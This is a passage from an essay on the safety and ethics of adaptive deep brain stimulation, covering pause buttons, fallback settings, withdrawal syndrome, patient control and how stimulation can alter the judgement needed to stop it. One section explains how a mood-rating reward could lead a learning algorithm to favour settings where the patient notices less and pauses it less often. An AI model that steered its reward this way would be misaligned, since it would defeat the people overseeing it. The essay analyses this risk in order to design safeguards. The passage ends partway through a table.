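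A remote stop would be faster than an in-person one. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed a researcher who wanted doctors to have a button for turning a patient's stimulation down or off remotely. The researcher also worried that this would give doctors remote control of the patient, and that someone might steal the access and push a patient into mania. Another interviewee thought clinicians should need the patient's permission every time. That would prevent much of the misuse but make the button useless when the patient is unconscious or too confused to answer.

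In a laboratory, the experimenter can watch the participant and stop stimulation at once. For example, lifting the coil off the head ends magnetic stimulation whatever the software is doing. Stopping is harder when a tablet sends commands to an implant every two seconds, as in the Duke team's clinic sessions. Closing the program on the tablet ends the commands, but the implant might keep delivering the last current it received. To avoid this, engineers could program the implant to return to a fixed fallback setting that the team has already tested if no command arrives for ten seconds.

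### What can happen when stimulation stops

Medtronic warns patients not to turn therapy off without first talking to their clinician, because their symptoms might return, which can be a medical emergency for some people. In dystonia, which causes prolonged muscle contractions, losing stimulation can lead to status dystonicus, a life-threatening worsening that needs immediate treatment. In epilepsy, stopping or even reducing stimulation may make seizures more frequent or severe, and may lead to status epilepticus, in which a seizure does not end on its own.

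People with Parkinson's disease who have had DBS for many years can develop DBS withdrawal syndrome if their implant fails. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024), part of a German treatment guideline, describes it as a potentially life-threatening condition that begins within hours to days of the failure. Patients become extremely slow and stiff, develop a fever, and may lose control of automatic functions such as blood pressure. Extra medication alone does not resolve it, and patients in one group kept getting worse even after doctors raised their medication to more than 3 grams a day. The main treatment is to restart stimulation as soon as possible.

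The guideline cites a hospital where surgeons removed parts of the DBS system from 15 of 434 patients because of infection. These patients went without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve managed at home, although their movement was much worse. Three developed withdrawal syndrome and needed intensive care, and two of them died.

*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) found that the battery had run out in 28 of 210 patients treated in Turkey. Most of these 28 patients had only a temporary worsening of their movement, but three (11 percent) needed intensive care. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 percent.

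In both studies, stimulation stopped because of a fault, an infection or an empty battery, and the patient could not simply turn it back on, so neither study measures the risk of pressing the off button. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues excluded deliberate switch-offs for programming or research. Researchers regularly turn DBS off for short tests. In *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (2025), participants spent at least 15 minutes without stimulation before a stepping task. A patient who turns stimulation off for a few minutes with the handset beside them is much safer than one whose battery dies far from a hospital.

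Turning off DBS is more dangerous for some patients than others. The German guideline lists as risk factors more than five years of stimulation, more than 15 years of disease, older age, and an excellent response to DBS with little need for medication. Some of the patients DBS has helped most may therefore be among those most at risk when it is turned off. The evidence for these risk factors comes from a small number of cases.

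Withdrawal syndrome is treatable if doctors act quickly. Surgeons normally wait six weeks to three months before replacing an infected system. In five patients with the syndrome, they waited an average of 23 days, and all five survived and regained their independence.

### Choosing and testing a fallback setting

For a patient who has moved from continuous to adaptive DBS, the obvious fallback is the old continuous setting, which the patient may have used for months. It is not always available, because the implant can sense only with certain combinations of electrode contacts. In 7 of 16 hemispheres, Busch and colleagues had to consider changing the stimulation settings before the Percept could record a signal. They checked the revised settings briefly in the clinic, then sent the patients home for two weeks with the option of returning to their previous programme if they got worse. The two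 weeks were meant for recording beta power, but they also allowed a possible fallback to be tested in daily life before adaptive stimulation began.

The clinician also has to choose the level of the fixed current. Among the Berlin patients who kept the same contact, pausing to the old continuous level would change the current by at most about a third of a milliampere on average. Returning to the lower limit would give more protection against dyskinesia, but in four of the eight patients the lower limit chosen while they were on medication proved too low. The upper limit could be too high shortly after a dose. The fallback has to be tolerable in every medication state, because nobody can predict when the patient will need it.

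Two studies of walking show how researchers set a minimum current. In *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, participants performed the stepping task without stimulation and then at a range of currents in random order. The researchers set the minimum at a current above zero that still gave an acceptable benefit. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes a simpler rule, under which the current could not fall below half of the patient's clinically optimised value. This kept other symptoms under treatment while the algorithm adjusted the current for walking. A fallback needs similar tests, but they must cover more than walking because a patient may spend days on the fallback.

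A clinician also has to test all the settings that will apply after a pause, including the frequency. One Berlin patient had been on 85 pulses a second because a higher frequency caused dyskinesia. With adaptive stimulation, the team could raise the frequency to the standard 125, and the patient had less tremor and dyskinesia. If a pause held the current constant but kept the frequency at 125, the dyskinesia might return. Storing the old programme as a separate group would also let the patient switch back to it.

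The best times to test a pause are when it is most likely to go wrong. The patient could press the button in the clinic soon after a dose, when too much current would show up as dyskinesia, and again just before the next dose, when too little would show up as stiffness. They could then spend a day and a night on the fallback at home. The clinician would need to repeat the test at later visits because the fallback current stays fixed as the disease advances. Otherwise, someone who pauses adaptive stimulation after two years could return to a setting chosen for their earlier symptoms.

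### Where overrides fail

An override can fail at any step between a problem arising and the system reaching a safe state. A pause button mainly improves the last step, and it doesn't help a patient who never notices the problem.

Patients often cannot feel changes in the current, especially slow ones. Several researchers interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues worried that patients would not know when a device was stimulating them inappropriately. One suggested that the device should alert the patient before lowering the current, so that the patient could refuse. This might work in dual-threshold mode, but in single-threshold mode it would produce far too many alerts to be useful.

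A sleeping patient cannot respond to an alert. In one ADAPT-PD participant, Stanslaski and colleagues recorded the stimulation current falling at night along with the brain signal. If the current falls too far, a patient may not find out until they wake up too stiff to reach the handset.

The decision can also be difficult for someone who is awake and has noticed the problem. The warning against switching off without talking to a clinician is medically sound, but following it means reaching one. Medtronic's American helpline, which handles technical questions, is open from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so a patient whose app stops working on Friday evening may wait more than 60 hours for help. The handbook has no such warning about pausing, so it is easier for a patient to decide alone to pause. Stimulation can also impair the judgement that the decision requires.

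Researchers can unintentionally discourage overrides. Busch and colleagues advise patients not to adjust the current or switch programmes while the team is recording beta power for the thresholds, because these changes make the recording harder to interpret. This is reasonable for two weeks, but some participants may put up with symptoms to avoid spoiling the data, so the team should tell them clearly that their comfort comes first.

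A stop or pause control works only if someone can operate it. DBS is contraindicated for people who cannot operate the patient control and lack the help to do so, and ADAPT-PD excluded people when they or their caregivers could not use it. These rules make sense, but they concern a person's general ability. A patient who can usually manage the app may be unable to tap a screen during severe stiffness or tremor, when they most need to. A helper can solve this only if they are present at the time.

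The handset and communicator can also run out of battery, and patients can lose them. The implant works without either, so treatment continues, but the algorithm also keeps running and the patient can no longer pause it. The physical buttons on the handset do not affect stimulation. A bedside button that could only pause adaptation would take fewer steps than the app, and pressing it by accident would do little harm if the fallback was good.

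Even a stop command that works may not produce a safe state immediately. The 15-minute wait in the stepping study let the effects of stimulation wear off. In the Tübingen experiment, the participants' motor cortex was still more excitable half an hour after learning ended. Stopping prevents further stimulation but does not reverse the effects of earlier stimulation, so an experimenter should keep watching the participant after pressing stop.

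A depleted battery can stop the implant without anyone choosing to stop it. When a Percept reaches the end of its service life, it no longer provides any therapy, so there is no fallback. The app displays a warning beforehand, but a patient who rarely opens the app may see it late. Rechargeable implants need 15 to 25 minutes of charging a day or 90 minutes a week, according to Pötter-Nerger and colleagues, and older patients with cognitive impairment sometimes forget to charge them. The guideline recommends checking the battery every three to six months.

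An automatic fallback could prevent some of these failures. For example, the implant could return to its fixed setting whenever the current had been at a limit for an hour, without waiting for the patient to notice and find the handset. It would sometimes do this when the patient needed the maximum current. With limits as narrow as those in Berlin, such a false alarm would usually lower the current by a few tenths of a milliampere, which seems acceptable in exchange for catching an error during the night. The fallback could not help with an empty battery, or with an error that kept the current between the limits.

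### How much control patients want

Patients may not want all the controls that engineers could give them. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease at the Cleveland Clinic who were about to receive continuous DBS. Before surgery and again three and six months after it, the patients rated how much control they wanted over the programming of their stimulator and how much control they had over their lives, on scales from 0 to 10. Over time, they wanted significantly less control of the stimulator but felt significantly more in control of their lives. The researchers had expected both ratings to rise.

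The two changes were weakly correlated (−0.31), so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Neither change was related to how much the patients' movement had improved on a standard scale.

The researchers also analysed interviews with 39 patients who completed all three. Patients could give reasons for more than one kind of control, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

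| Patients who gave reasons for wanting | Before surgery | 3 months after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control of the stimulator | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the DBS team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The researchers' definition of "no control" still included turning the device on and off, so the last row does not show that patients would give up the off switch. The patients did not want to choose the settings, and many said they trusted the team's expertise or were afraid of harming themselves.

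Researchers who develop adaptive systems are divided over patients' control of stimulation. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 people who worked on DBS trials, nearly all of them on adaptive systems, and 57 percent raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. More of them raised data privacy (91 percent) and safety (83 percent). The 57 percent includes everyone who brought up the topic, whether or not they thought patients had too little control. One interviewee considered the problem largely solved because patients can switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time.

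Other researchers wanted to limit the control given to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons may place these patients' electrodes in the brain's reward circuit, and the researchers feared that patients would overstimulate themselves. One called it "a wise precaution" to let them turn the device on or off but not adjust it. Researchers were willing to give more freedom to people with essential tremor, whose electrodes are elsewhere in the brain. The restriction may well be justified, but it leaves the settings to a clinician without the patient having chosen that.

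### Delegation or dependence

The Cleveland patients appear to have chosen to let clinicians control the settings, and people who delegate in this way can still change their minds. Merner and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the patients tried living with the device, found that the team was good at programming it, and handed over a technical job to get on with their lives. The researchers also point to an earlier study in which most patients with DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder preferred clinicians to control the settings.

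The patients may have adapted their wishes to what was available. They could only turn the stimulator on or off, and the clinic rarely advised people with Parkinson's disease to turn it off. Before surgery, several patients regarded an on/off switch as no control at all, but by the end of the study they felt that it gave them primary control. They may have learned how much the switch could do, or lowered their expectations. Their greater sense of control over their lives does not show which explanation is right, because an effective treatment could produce it even if they had no say in the settings.

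The patients' reasons, mainly trust and satisfaction, support the first reading. But the study followed them for only six months after surgery, and about three-quarters of them were men, most of them white. Their trust may also have been unusually high because they had agreed to take part in research with their own DBS team. The German guideline counts stimulation as a risk factor for withdrawal syndrome only after five years, so the interviews took place long before physical dependence was likely to limit anyone's choice.

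Patients can depend physically on a treatment and still be justified in delegating control of it, provided they could take that control back if they wanted to. People with diabetes, for example, depend on insulin and can reasonably leave the dose to a doctor. Researchers could test whether patients are able to take back control by letting them adjust the current within a safe range and teaching them how. Patients who then leave the current alone have delegated the task. Without that option, they may simply have got used to being unable to change it. Merner and colleagues likewise recommend comparing devices that offer patients different amounts of control.

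Adaptive stimulation also changes who or what patients must trust. The Cleveland patients left their settings to people they met at appointments and could argue with. One said, as many others implied, that the programmer was doing the job and it was "working great". Patients with adaptive implants leave part of that job to an algorithm, and the study cannot show whether the Cleveland patients would be equally willing to do that.

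## When stimulation changes the judgement behind an override

A patient who has left the settings to an algorithm can take them back only by deciding to do so. If the device acts on mood or motivation, the brain that makes this decision is one the device is already changing. The worry has four steps:

1. A participant uses an override only if they judge that the system should stop or change.
2. That judgement depends on the state of their brain.
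3. The algorithm changes the state of their brain.
4. So the algorithm can change whether the participant stops it.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because an algorithm may quieten one circuit without affecting those a person uses to decide whether to continue. The argument needs a stronger step 3, stating that the algorithm changes the processes behind this particular judgement enough to alter the outcome. That is true of some devices, at some settings, in some people.

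Even with the stronger premise, the argument shows only that stimulation influences the participant's judgement, not that this is harmful. Stimulation that lowers someone's mood may make them quicker to switch it off. The danger is a fault that makes the stimulation wrong and also makes the participant content with it. Most faults cause discomfort, so participants complain, but a participant who is content will not.

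A test of mental capacity may miss a change in judgement caused by stimulation. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish "threshold effects", in which stimulation gives or takes away capacity, from "supra-threshold effects", in which the patient has capacity throughout but chooses differently. Their hypothetical patient Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease that lowers her mood. When it is on, she turns down a demanding operation that might remove her bowel cancer, but when it is off, she feels able to face the operation. She fully understands her options both times. Similarly, a clinician who checked only whether a participant understood the off switch would miss a change in how willing they were to use it.

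### Mania, euphoria and compulsive use

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his insight and judgement but worsened his movement so much that he could not leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the margin between the two had narrowed as his disease progressed.

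The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, severely disabled but clear-headed, or on a psychiatric ward with it, able to move but manic. His doctors considered him competent when stimulation was off, so they asked him to decide then. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there, as he wished.

Asking the patient with the stimulator off kept mania from influencing his decision, but the experience of being bedridden may have influenced it just as strongly. While competent, he also chose a state in which he would not be competent to change his mind. That can be a reasonable choice, and many people might make it, but from then on somebody else had to monitor whether it still served his interests.

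The euphoria case is harder to interpret. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published it as "How Happy Is Too Happy?" The patient, a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the patient to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports his answers.

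| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the patient compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts. The next day he asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused. The patient accepted this at the time but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

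The man made the request at 3 volts, the setting at which he had rated himself about normal, and nothing in the account suggests that he lacked capacity. He may simply have known what 4 volts felt like and preferred it. Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels on request, since patients do not calibrate their own pacemakers either. The counterargument in Nautilus is that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. In either case, a minute or two at a high setting created a wish that outlasted the stimulation at that level, and a device that simply followed the patient's adjustments would have given him the higher setting.

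*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who could control the strength of stimulation from an electrode implanted in her right thalamus for chronic pain. She found that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. According to the case description, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

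She could switch the device off or turn it down whenever she liked, which is more control than a Percept patient has, but this did not protect her. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back a short while later. When she asked for limits, she seems to have judged correctly that she should stop but been unable to act on that judgement for long. Stimulation can therefore make an override ineffective even when a participant's judgement is sound, by weakening their ability to keep to a decision to stop.

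These are single cases that doctors published because they were unusual, so they cannot show how often such effects occur. No algorithm was involved, and a clinician or the patient chose the current. The cases support the stronger version of step 3, that stimulation can alter the processes behind an override, but they do not show whether an algorithm would find the settings that do this.

### Where the argument barely applies

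This argument raises little concern for many patients with tremor. They and the people around them can see a shaking hand, so if an algorithm misreads their tremor, they will probably notice and want it to stop.

The diagnosis alone does not settle this, though. The man with mania had a movement disorder, and surgeons had placed his electrodes in one of the usual targets for it. Mind Hacks mentions another man, described in 2005, who had Parkinson's disease and grew fond of the morphine-like sensation he got from switching his stimulator on and off.

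Psychiatric implants also differ from one another. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, targets a region she associates with psychological pain. She told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system instead would produce people who demand more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates a reward pathway, replied that his group had never seen hypomania, a milder form of mania, in those patients, and that too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both researchers have an interest in defending their own approach, but if Schläpfer is right, patients with some reward-system electrodes can still notice excess stimulation and dislike it.

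A team therefore learns more by testing a particular electrode and range of current than by considering the disease. Before the algorithm takes over, the team could raise the current in steps, as Synofzik did, and at each step ask how the participant feels and whether they would want to turn it down. An algorithm is much safer in a range where too much current makes people feel worse than in one where it makes them feel wonderful.

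### Closed-loop implants for depression

The argument is most likely to apply to depression, because a device that treats it has to change mood and motivation. Conventional stimulation has had mixed results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a review, cites one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, and two large trials that ended early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and the control group. The review attributes the variation to differences between patients, who may need different targets and settings, and suggests stimulating only when the patient's brain state calls for it.

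Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues tried closed-loop stimulation on one patient at the University of California, San Francisco, a 36-year-old woman who had suffered from depression since childhood (*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, 2021). According to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Highly Individualized Deep-Brain Stimulation Helps a Patient With Severe Treatment-Resistant Depression*, she was the first person with a psychiatric illness to benefit from it.

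The team first used temporary electrodes for several days and found that fast gamma activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, accompanied her symptoms. Stimulating the ventral striatum and the fibres next to it, which belong to the reward system, relieved them. A permanent implant then detected the gamma activity and responded with six-second bursts of 1 milliampere, up to 300 times a day. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from above 30 to 14 within about two weeks, and some months later to below 10, which counts as remission.

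The ceiling of 300 bursts allows half an hour of stimulation a day, about 2 percent of the time. It applies whatever the patient's mood and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so it is the kind of safeguard the argument calls for. But it doesn't limit the effect of the stimulation it allows. Half an hour was enough to lift her depression lastingly, so it could presumably also change how she thought about the device during the rest of the day.

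The researchers chose both the signal and the response, and the implant did not adjust its rule based on how the participant said she felt. The study's summary reports that her depression improved quickly and stayed improved, but includes nothing about which controls she had or whether she used them. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that implanting several exploratory electrodes is traumatic and had until then been reserved for severe epilepsy. Such studies are therefore likely to stay small, and rare effects on judgement will take a long time to detect.

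On 24 November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University in China unveiled DeepAxtiv, a newer system that selects a target for each patient, derives indicators of depressive symptoms from brain activity, and adjusts the stimulation. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded and five reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. The study had no control group, and the team has not published a paper. Two large controlled trials of conventional stimulation had failed to show a difference, so six uncontrolled successes are weak evidence that the device works.

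The best evidence comes from a 30-year-old woman whose symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on. Inside BCI notes that there is no report of blinding, so she may have known whether the stimulation was on.

Almost nothing about patient control is public. The team has not described whether patients can pause the adaptation, what they return to if they do, or who decides what counts as a good result. Yicai Global's *Chinese Research Team Unveils Brain-Computer Interface Device for Hard-to-Treat Depression* (2026) says the adaptive component optimises the stimulation settings but does not specify what it optimises them for. The company behind the device plans registration trials in 2027, which could collect this information with little extra effort, for instance by recording every pause and the patient's reason for it.

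### Mood ratings as a reward

An algorithm that learns how to treat depression needs a number to increase. The participant's own mood rating is the obvious candidate, since it is easy to collect and close to what the treatment is meant to improve. It is also the number most exposed to this problem, because the algorithm tries to raise the same report that ought to reveal an error.

An algorithm that maximised the German patient's happiness score would have chosen 4 volts over the 3 that he and his doctor agreed on. Subtracting his anxiety score from his happiness score would not have helped, because 4 volts also removed his anxiety. A reward that peaks at a chosen happiness rating does better. With a target of 6, a setting of 2 volts would miss by three points and 4 volts by four, and 3 volts would come closest as long as "normal" meant 5 or 6. But somebody has to decide how happy the participant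 should be, which this patient and his doctor disagreed about.

A rating can also rise while the illness stays the same. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose compulsions had not diminished after surgery, but who suddenly felt very happy at one setting and asked him to leave it there. He switched the device off. An algorithm working from her mood ratings would have recorded that setting as a success and kept it. She might have wanted that, but on reflection she might also have wanted to spend less of her time on compulsions, and mood ratings don't measure progress towards that aim.

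The reward can favour settings at which participants pause the algorithm less often. In a hypothetical example, a woman rates her mood at 6 under both settings A and B. Under A she pauses the algorithm on one day in ten, because she sometimes notices that the stimulation makes her hasty. Under B she has stopped noticing and pauses on one day in fifty. If the reward is the sum of her daily ratings until she pauses, it averages about 60 points under A and 300 under B. The algorithm will learn to choose B, although she feels no better there and no engineer programmed it to avoid being paused. A setting that raised her mood to 9 but left her as alert as under A would average only about 90.

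Engineers can remove this incentive by scoring a paused day at her usual rating, so that a pause doesn't lower the algorithm's score, but the algorithm would still tend towards 4 volts.

No published study appears to have shown an algorithm doing any of this to a person. The learning systems that researchers have tested in people used other rewards, such as muscle responses, beta power or tremor, and the San Francisco implant followed a fixed rule. In the human cases, some settings raised a rating beyond what a doctor would choose, and some people wanted to stay at those settings or could not stay away from them. The risk is a prediction, but it needs few assumptions, because an algorithm that searched the same range for the highest rating would have a good chance of finding such a setting.

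### The objection from illness

Illness can distort judgement too. A severely depressed person may switch off a helpful device because nothing seems worth the trouble, and a person with compulsions may be unable to do what they most want. If stimulation lifts the depression, the person may judge more freely with it than without it, and the stimulation alone is no reason to distrust their judgement. Meier and D'Sa give the example of Margaret, an invented patient with epilepsy who can make complicated decisions only while her stimulator is on. They also point out that a device can become part of a person's identity over time, so a preference expressed under stimulation may be authentic.

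This is a good objection. It shows that a person's judgement without stimulation is not necessarily more their own, and should not always be final. It also counts against any safeguard that switches the device off whenever there is doubt, because a relapse into depression can bring a risk of suicide and may be more dangerous than being a little too cheerful.

It weakens the argument about overrides less. That argument requires only that stimulation can go wrong in a way that hides the mistake from the person who is supposed to catch it, whether or not their unstimulated state is healthy or authentic. This can happen even to someone the device has helped, because an algorithm that restores a person's judgement at one setting may impair it at another. The German patient was better off at 3 volts than at 1, but that doesn't show whether he would have been better off at 4.

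When a device acts on mood, a user's later approval of the change is a much weaker test of whether the new outlook is their own, because raising someone's mood tends to produce approval. Some philosophers hold that a new outlook is a person's own if they understand how it came about and approve of it, which seems a sensible test for ordinary treatments. Rainey and Erden raise a related worry about responsibility. By choosing such a system, a user may bring about a condition in which they respond less to reasons, including reasons to stop using it.

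The objection points to a possible remedy. If treatment restores a participant's judgement for a time, they are best placed during that period to decide what should happen if it later declines.

### Limits and instructions agreed beforehand

The simplest measure is a limit that the participant accepts before the algorithm starts and cannot remove on the spot, whatever their later mood. It might be a maximum current, a maximum daily dose as in San Francisco, or a ban on certain electrode contacts. Tesink and colleagues explain the need for such limits by describing a surgeon who has permission only to remove an ovarian cyst but, seeing something suspicious, performs another procedure as well. They argue that a novel pattern of stimulation can likewise be a new intervention that needs new consent.

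Such a limit failed for the woman with the thalamic electrode, who asked for one and then demanded its removal, because the people around her gave way each time. A firmer arrangement would let the participant lower the current or pause the algorithm immediately, at any hour and without giving a reason, but would require a conversation and a wait of several days before raising a limit. A three-day wait would not have frustrated the German patient much if he had thought the increase through, and it would have given a passing enthusiasm time to fade.

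A current limit set in advance lets a past decision govern the present, which is what Rainey and Erden dislike about closed loops. But it restricts only increases in stimulation, and the participant can always turn the stimulation down. The larger weakness is that limiting the current does not limit its effects on a person over months, as the San Francisco dose shows.

An advance instruction lists the effects that should count as a warning and what should happen if they appear. The participant writes it while they and their doctor agree that they are well. It might read: "If I sleep less than four hours for three nights running and my sister says I am spending recklessly, return the implant to its fixed setting, even if I object." Signs like these are better than "if I am not myself", because a manic person will feel entirely themselves, and other people can check hours of sleep and bank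 statements.

Even good instructions will sometimes be triggered wrongly, since a person who has just fallen in love may also sleep little and spend too much. The instruction should therefore lead only to something mild and reversible, such as a few days on a fallback setting the participant has already tried. A harder problem arises when the participant objects and still has capacity. Meier and D'Sa point out that in England and Wales a competent patient's latest decision overrides earlier ones, so a clinician could not simply enforce the older instruction. The instruction would bind in a clear case such as the man with mania, but much less in the supra-threshold cases, where the participant understands everything and merely wants something different. In those cases it may work mainly as a reminder written by the participant, which is perhaps harder to dismiss than a doctor's advice.

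### Reviews at another setting

Leentjens's team took its patient's decision with the stimulation off, and Meier and D'Sa want to make a similar check routine. They propose asking patients about important treatment decisions twice, with the stimulator on and with it off. If the answers agree, they see no need for further investigation. If the answers differ, they describe five ways to proceed:

- follow the answer given in the patient's usual state
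- follow the latest answer
- follow the earliest answer
- show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state and ask again
- change the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states

They do not choose among the options, because that would mean taking a position on what makes a preference authentic. But some options are clearly worse for deciding whether to keep an algorithm running. The algorithm produces the patient's usual state, so following the patient's usual answer means relying on judgement that the stimulation may have changed. Following the latest answer makes the decision depend on which state the clinician happened to test last.

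Showing the patient their own earlier reasons seems most promising. A participant who reads "I want this off because I no longer care whether my children visit" has a specific reason to respond to, whatever their mood. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge that the patient always reads the reasons with stimulation either on or off, and so has no neutral position from which to compare them. The procedure also takes a lot of a clinician's time. Redesigning the options can work well for a closed loop, because a team can often offer something between the current algorithm and no stimulation, such as a lower ceiling on stimulation.

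Switching off is often the wrong comparison for a mood implant. The effects of deep brain stimulation can take up to a few hours to wear off, and mood may take longer to settle. The DeepAxtiv patient's relapse suggests that a review at zero stimulation could lead to relapse, and some patients also face withdrawal effects. Meier and D'Sa consider their check less suited to psychiatric implants, because it might cause extreme distress or danger, and impractical for magnetic stimulation, because the effects last too long after a session.

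Holding the implant at a fixed setting that the participant has already tried is kinder than switching it off. It also allows a more precise comparison between the algorithm and steady stimulation, so the participant can reject the algorithm without rejecting the treatment. The fixed setting must not be the one suspected of affecting the participant's judgement. If the current has crept up to a level that makes someone euphoric, they will still be euphoric when asked again at that level. The team needs to choose the setting before the algorithm begins to learn, and to schedule reviews in advance, because a person who feels marvellous is unlikely to request one.

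Agreement between the two answers is also weaker evidence than Meier and D'Sa recognize. They acknowledge that long stimulation may cause changes that do not reverse when it stops. The participant would then give the same answer with stimulation on or off because the device had altered both answers.

### An independent person who can stop the system

In the thalamic case, other people noticed a problem that the patient could not act on. According to Nautilus, her family eventually pressed her to seek help, but this took about two years. An independent person with the power to pause the device could have acted sooner, provided they knew what to look for and whom to call.

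A member of the research team is poorly placed to hold the pause button, because the team wants its data and may hope the device works. A relative knows the participant well enough to notice that a generous person has become reckless, which Meier and D'Sa doubt most clinicians could do. But relatives have their own interests. A woman whose depression lifts may decide to leave her husband, and he may sincerely believe that the implant is making her do it. If he can pause the stimulation, he can end the treatment that made her decision possible.

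The power should therefore be narrow. The independent person could return the implant to the participant's tested fallback for, say, 72 hours, during which a clinician who does not work on the study would speak to both that person and the participant. The independent person could not raise the current, restart the algorithm or extend the pause alone. This one-way design matters because the opposite power, to stimulate someone for their own good, is plausible. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019) explained in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* that the law of England and Wales, as it then stood, could permit deep brain stimulation for a psychiatric disorder without the patient's consent.

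The participant must also agree to the arrangement in advance, since Meier and D'Sa hold that clinicians may not insist on changing the settings of a patient who has capacity. The person the participant names should meet with the participant regularly from the start, before anything goes wrong. Someone who first visits in the sixth month cannot tell whether a cheerful, decisive participant has recovered or is beginning to lose control.

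## Whether participants can tell who is in control

Participants can lose control even when stimulation has not impaired their judgement. An algorithm may stop following their commands while everything on the screen still looks right, and participants will not press a stop button if they cannot perceive the fault. Psychologists have tested how well people perceive such faults by secretly changing what a brain-controlled cursor or hand does, then asking the participant who was in control.

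### A cursor that stopped listening

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. A decoder read the imagined movement from their EEG. On each trial an arrow showed which way to go, and the researchers sometimes delayed the cursor, reversed it, or moved it at random, independently of the brain signals. Participants then answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control of it.

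| What the cursor did | Trials on which participants felt in control |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoder at once | 84% |
| Followed the decoder after 3.75 seconds | 58% |
| Moved opposite to the decoder's reading | 20 to 34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% |

The decoder identified the imagined hand correctly about 77 to 80 percent of the time in all these conditions, so participants' actual control of the signal hardly varied. Their answers depended on how often the cursor moved in the arrow's direction. When it did so roughly 62 to 68 percent of the time, they were as likely to say yes as no. Once Evans and colleagues had accounted for the cursor's direction, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variation. When the cursor was reversed, it moved in the arrow's direction only if the decoder was wrong, and participants tended to claim control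 of those movements too.

Participants in the experiment had instructions to keep imagining the hand the arrow called for, whatever the cursor did. This ruled out the simplest way to tell whether they were in control, which is to imagine the other hand and see whether the cursor follows. Someone using an interface at home could try this.

Designers can also deliberately make users feel more in control. *Mine Works Better*, a paper on brain-controlled virtual hands, describes an experiment in which people steered a robot's movements and rated their sense of agency. With a genuine success rate of 80 percent, the average rating was 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added fake successes to bring the success rate to 90 percent, the average rating rose to 4.6. In another study, feedback that overstated performance helped people who had been poor at producing the right brain signal but made those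 who had been good at it worse. An interface that hides its errors could therefore make a skilled user feel more in control while their actual control declines.

### A hand that moved the wrong way

People are much better at noticing when an interface does something they did not want. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a man who had lost the use of his hands in a diving accident. Electrodes in his motor cortex picked up his attempts to move his right hand or thumb, and a sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles to carry out the movement. A screen hid his arm and showed a virtual hand in its place. The researchers covertly made the virtual hand, the real one or both do the opposite of the movement they had asked him to make. After each trial he answered "Are you the one who generated the movement?" and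 rated his confidence from 0 to 100.

| What varied | Feedback | "Yes" answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
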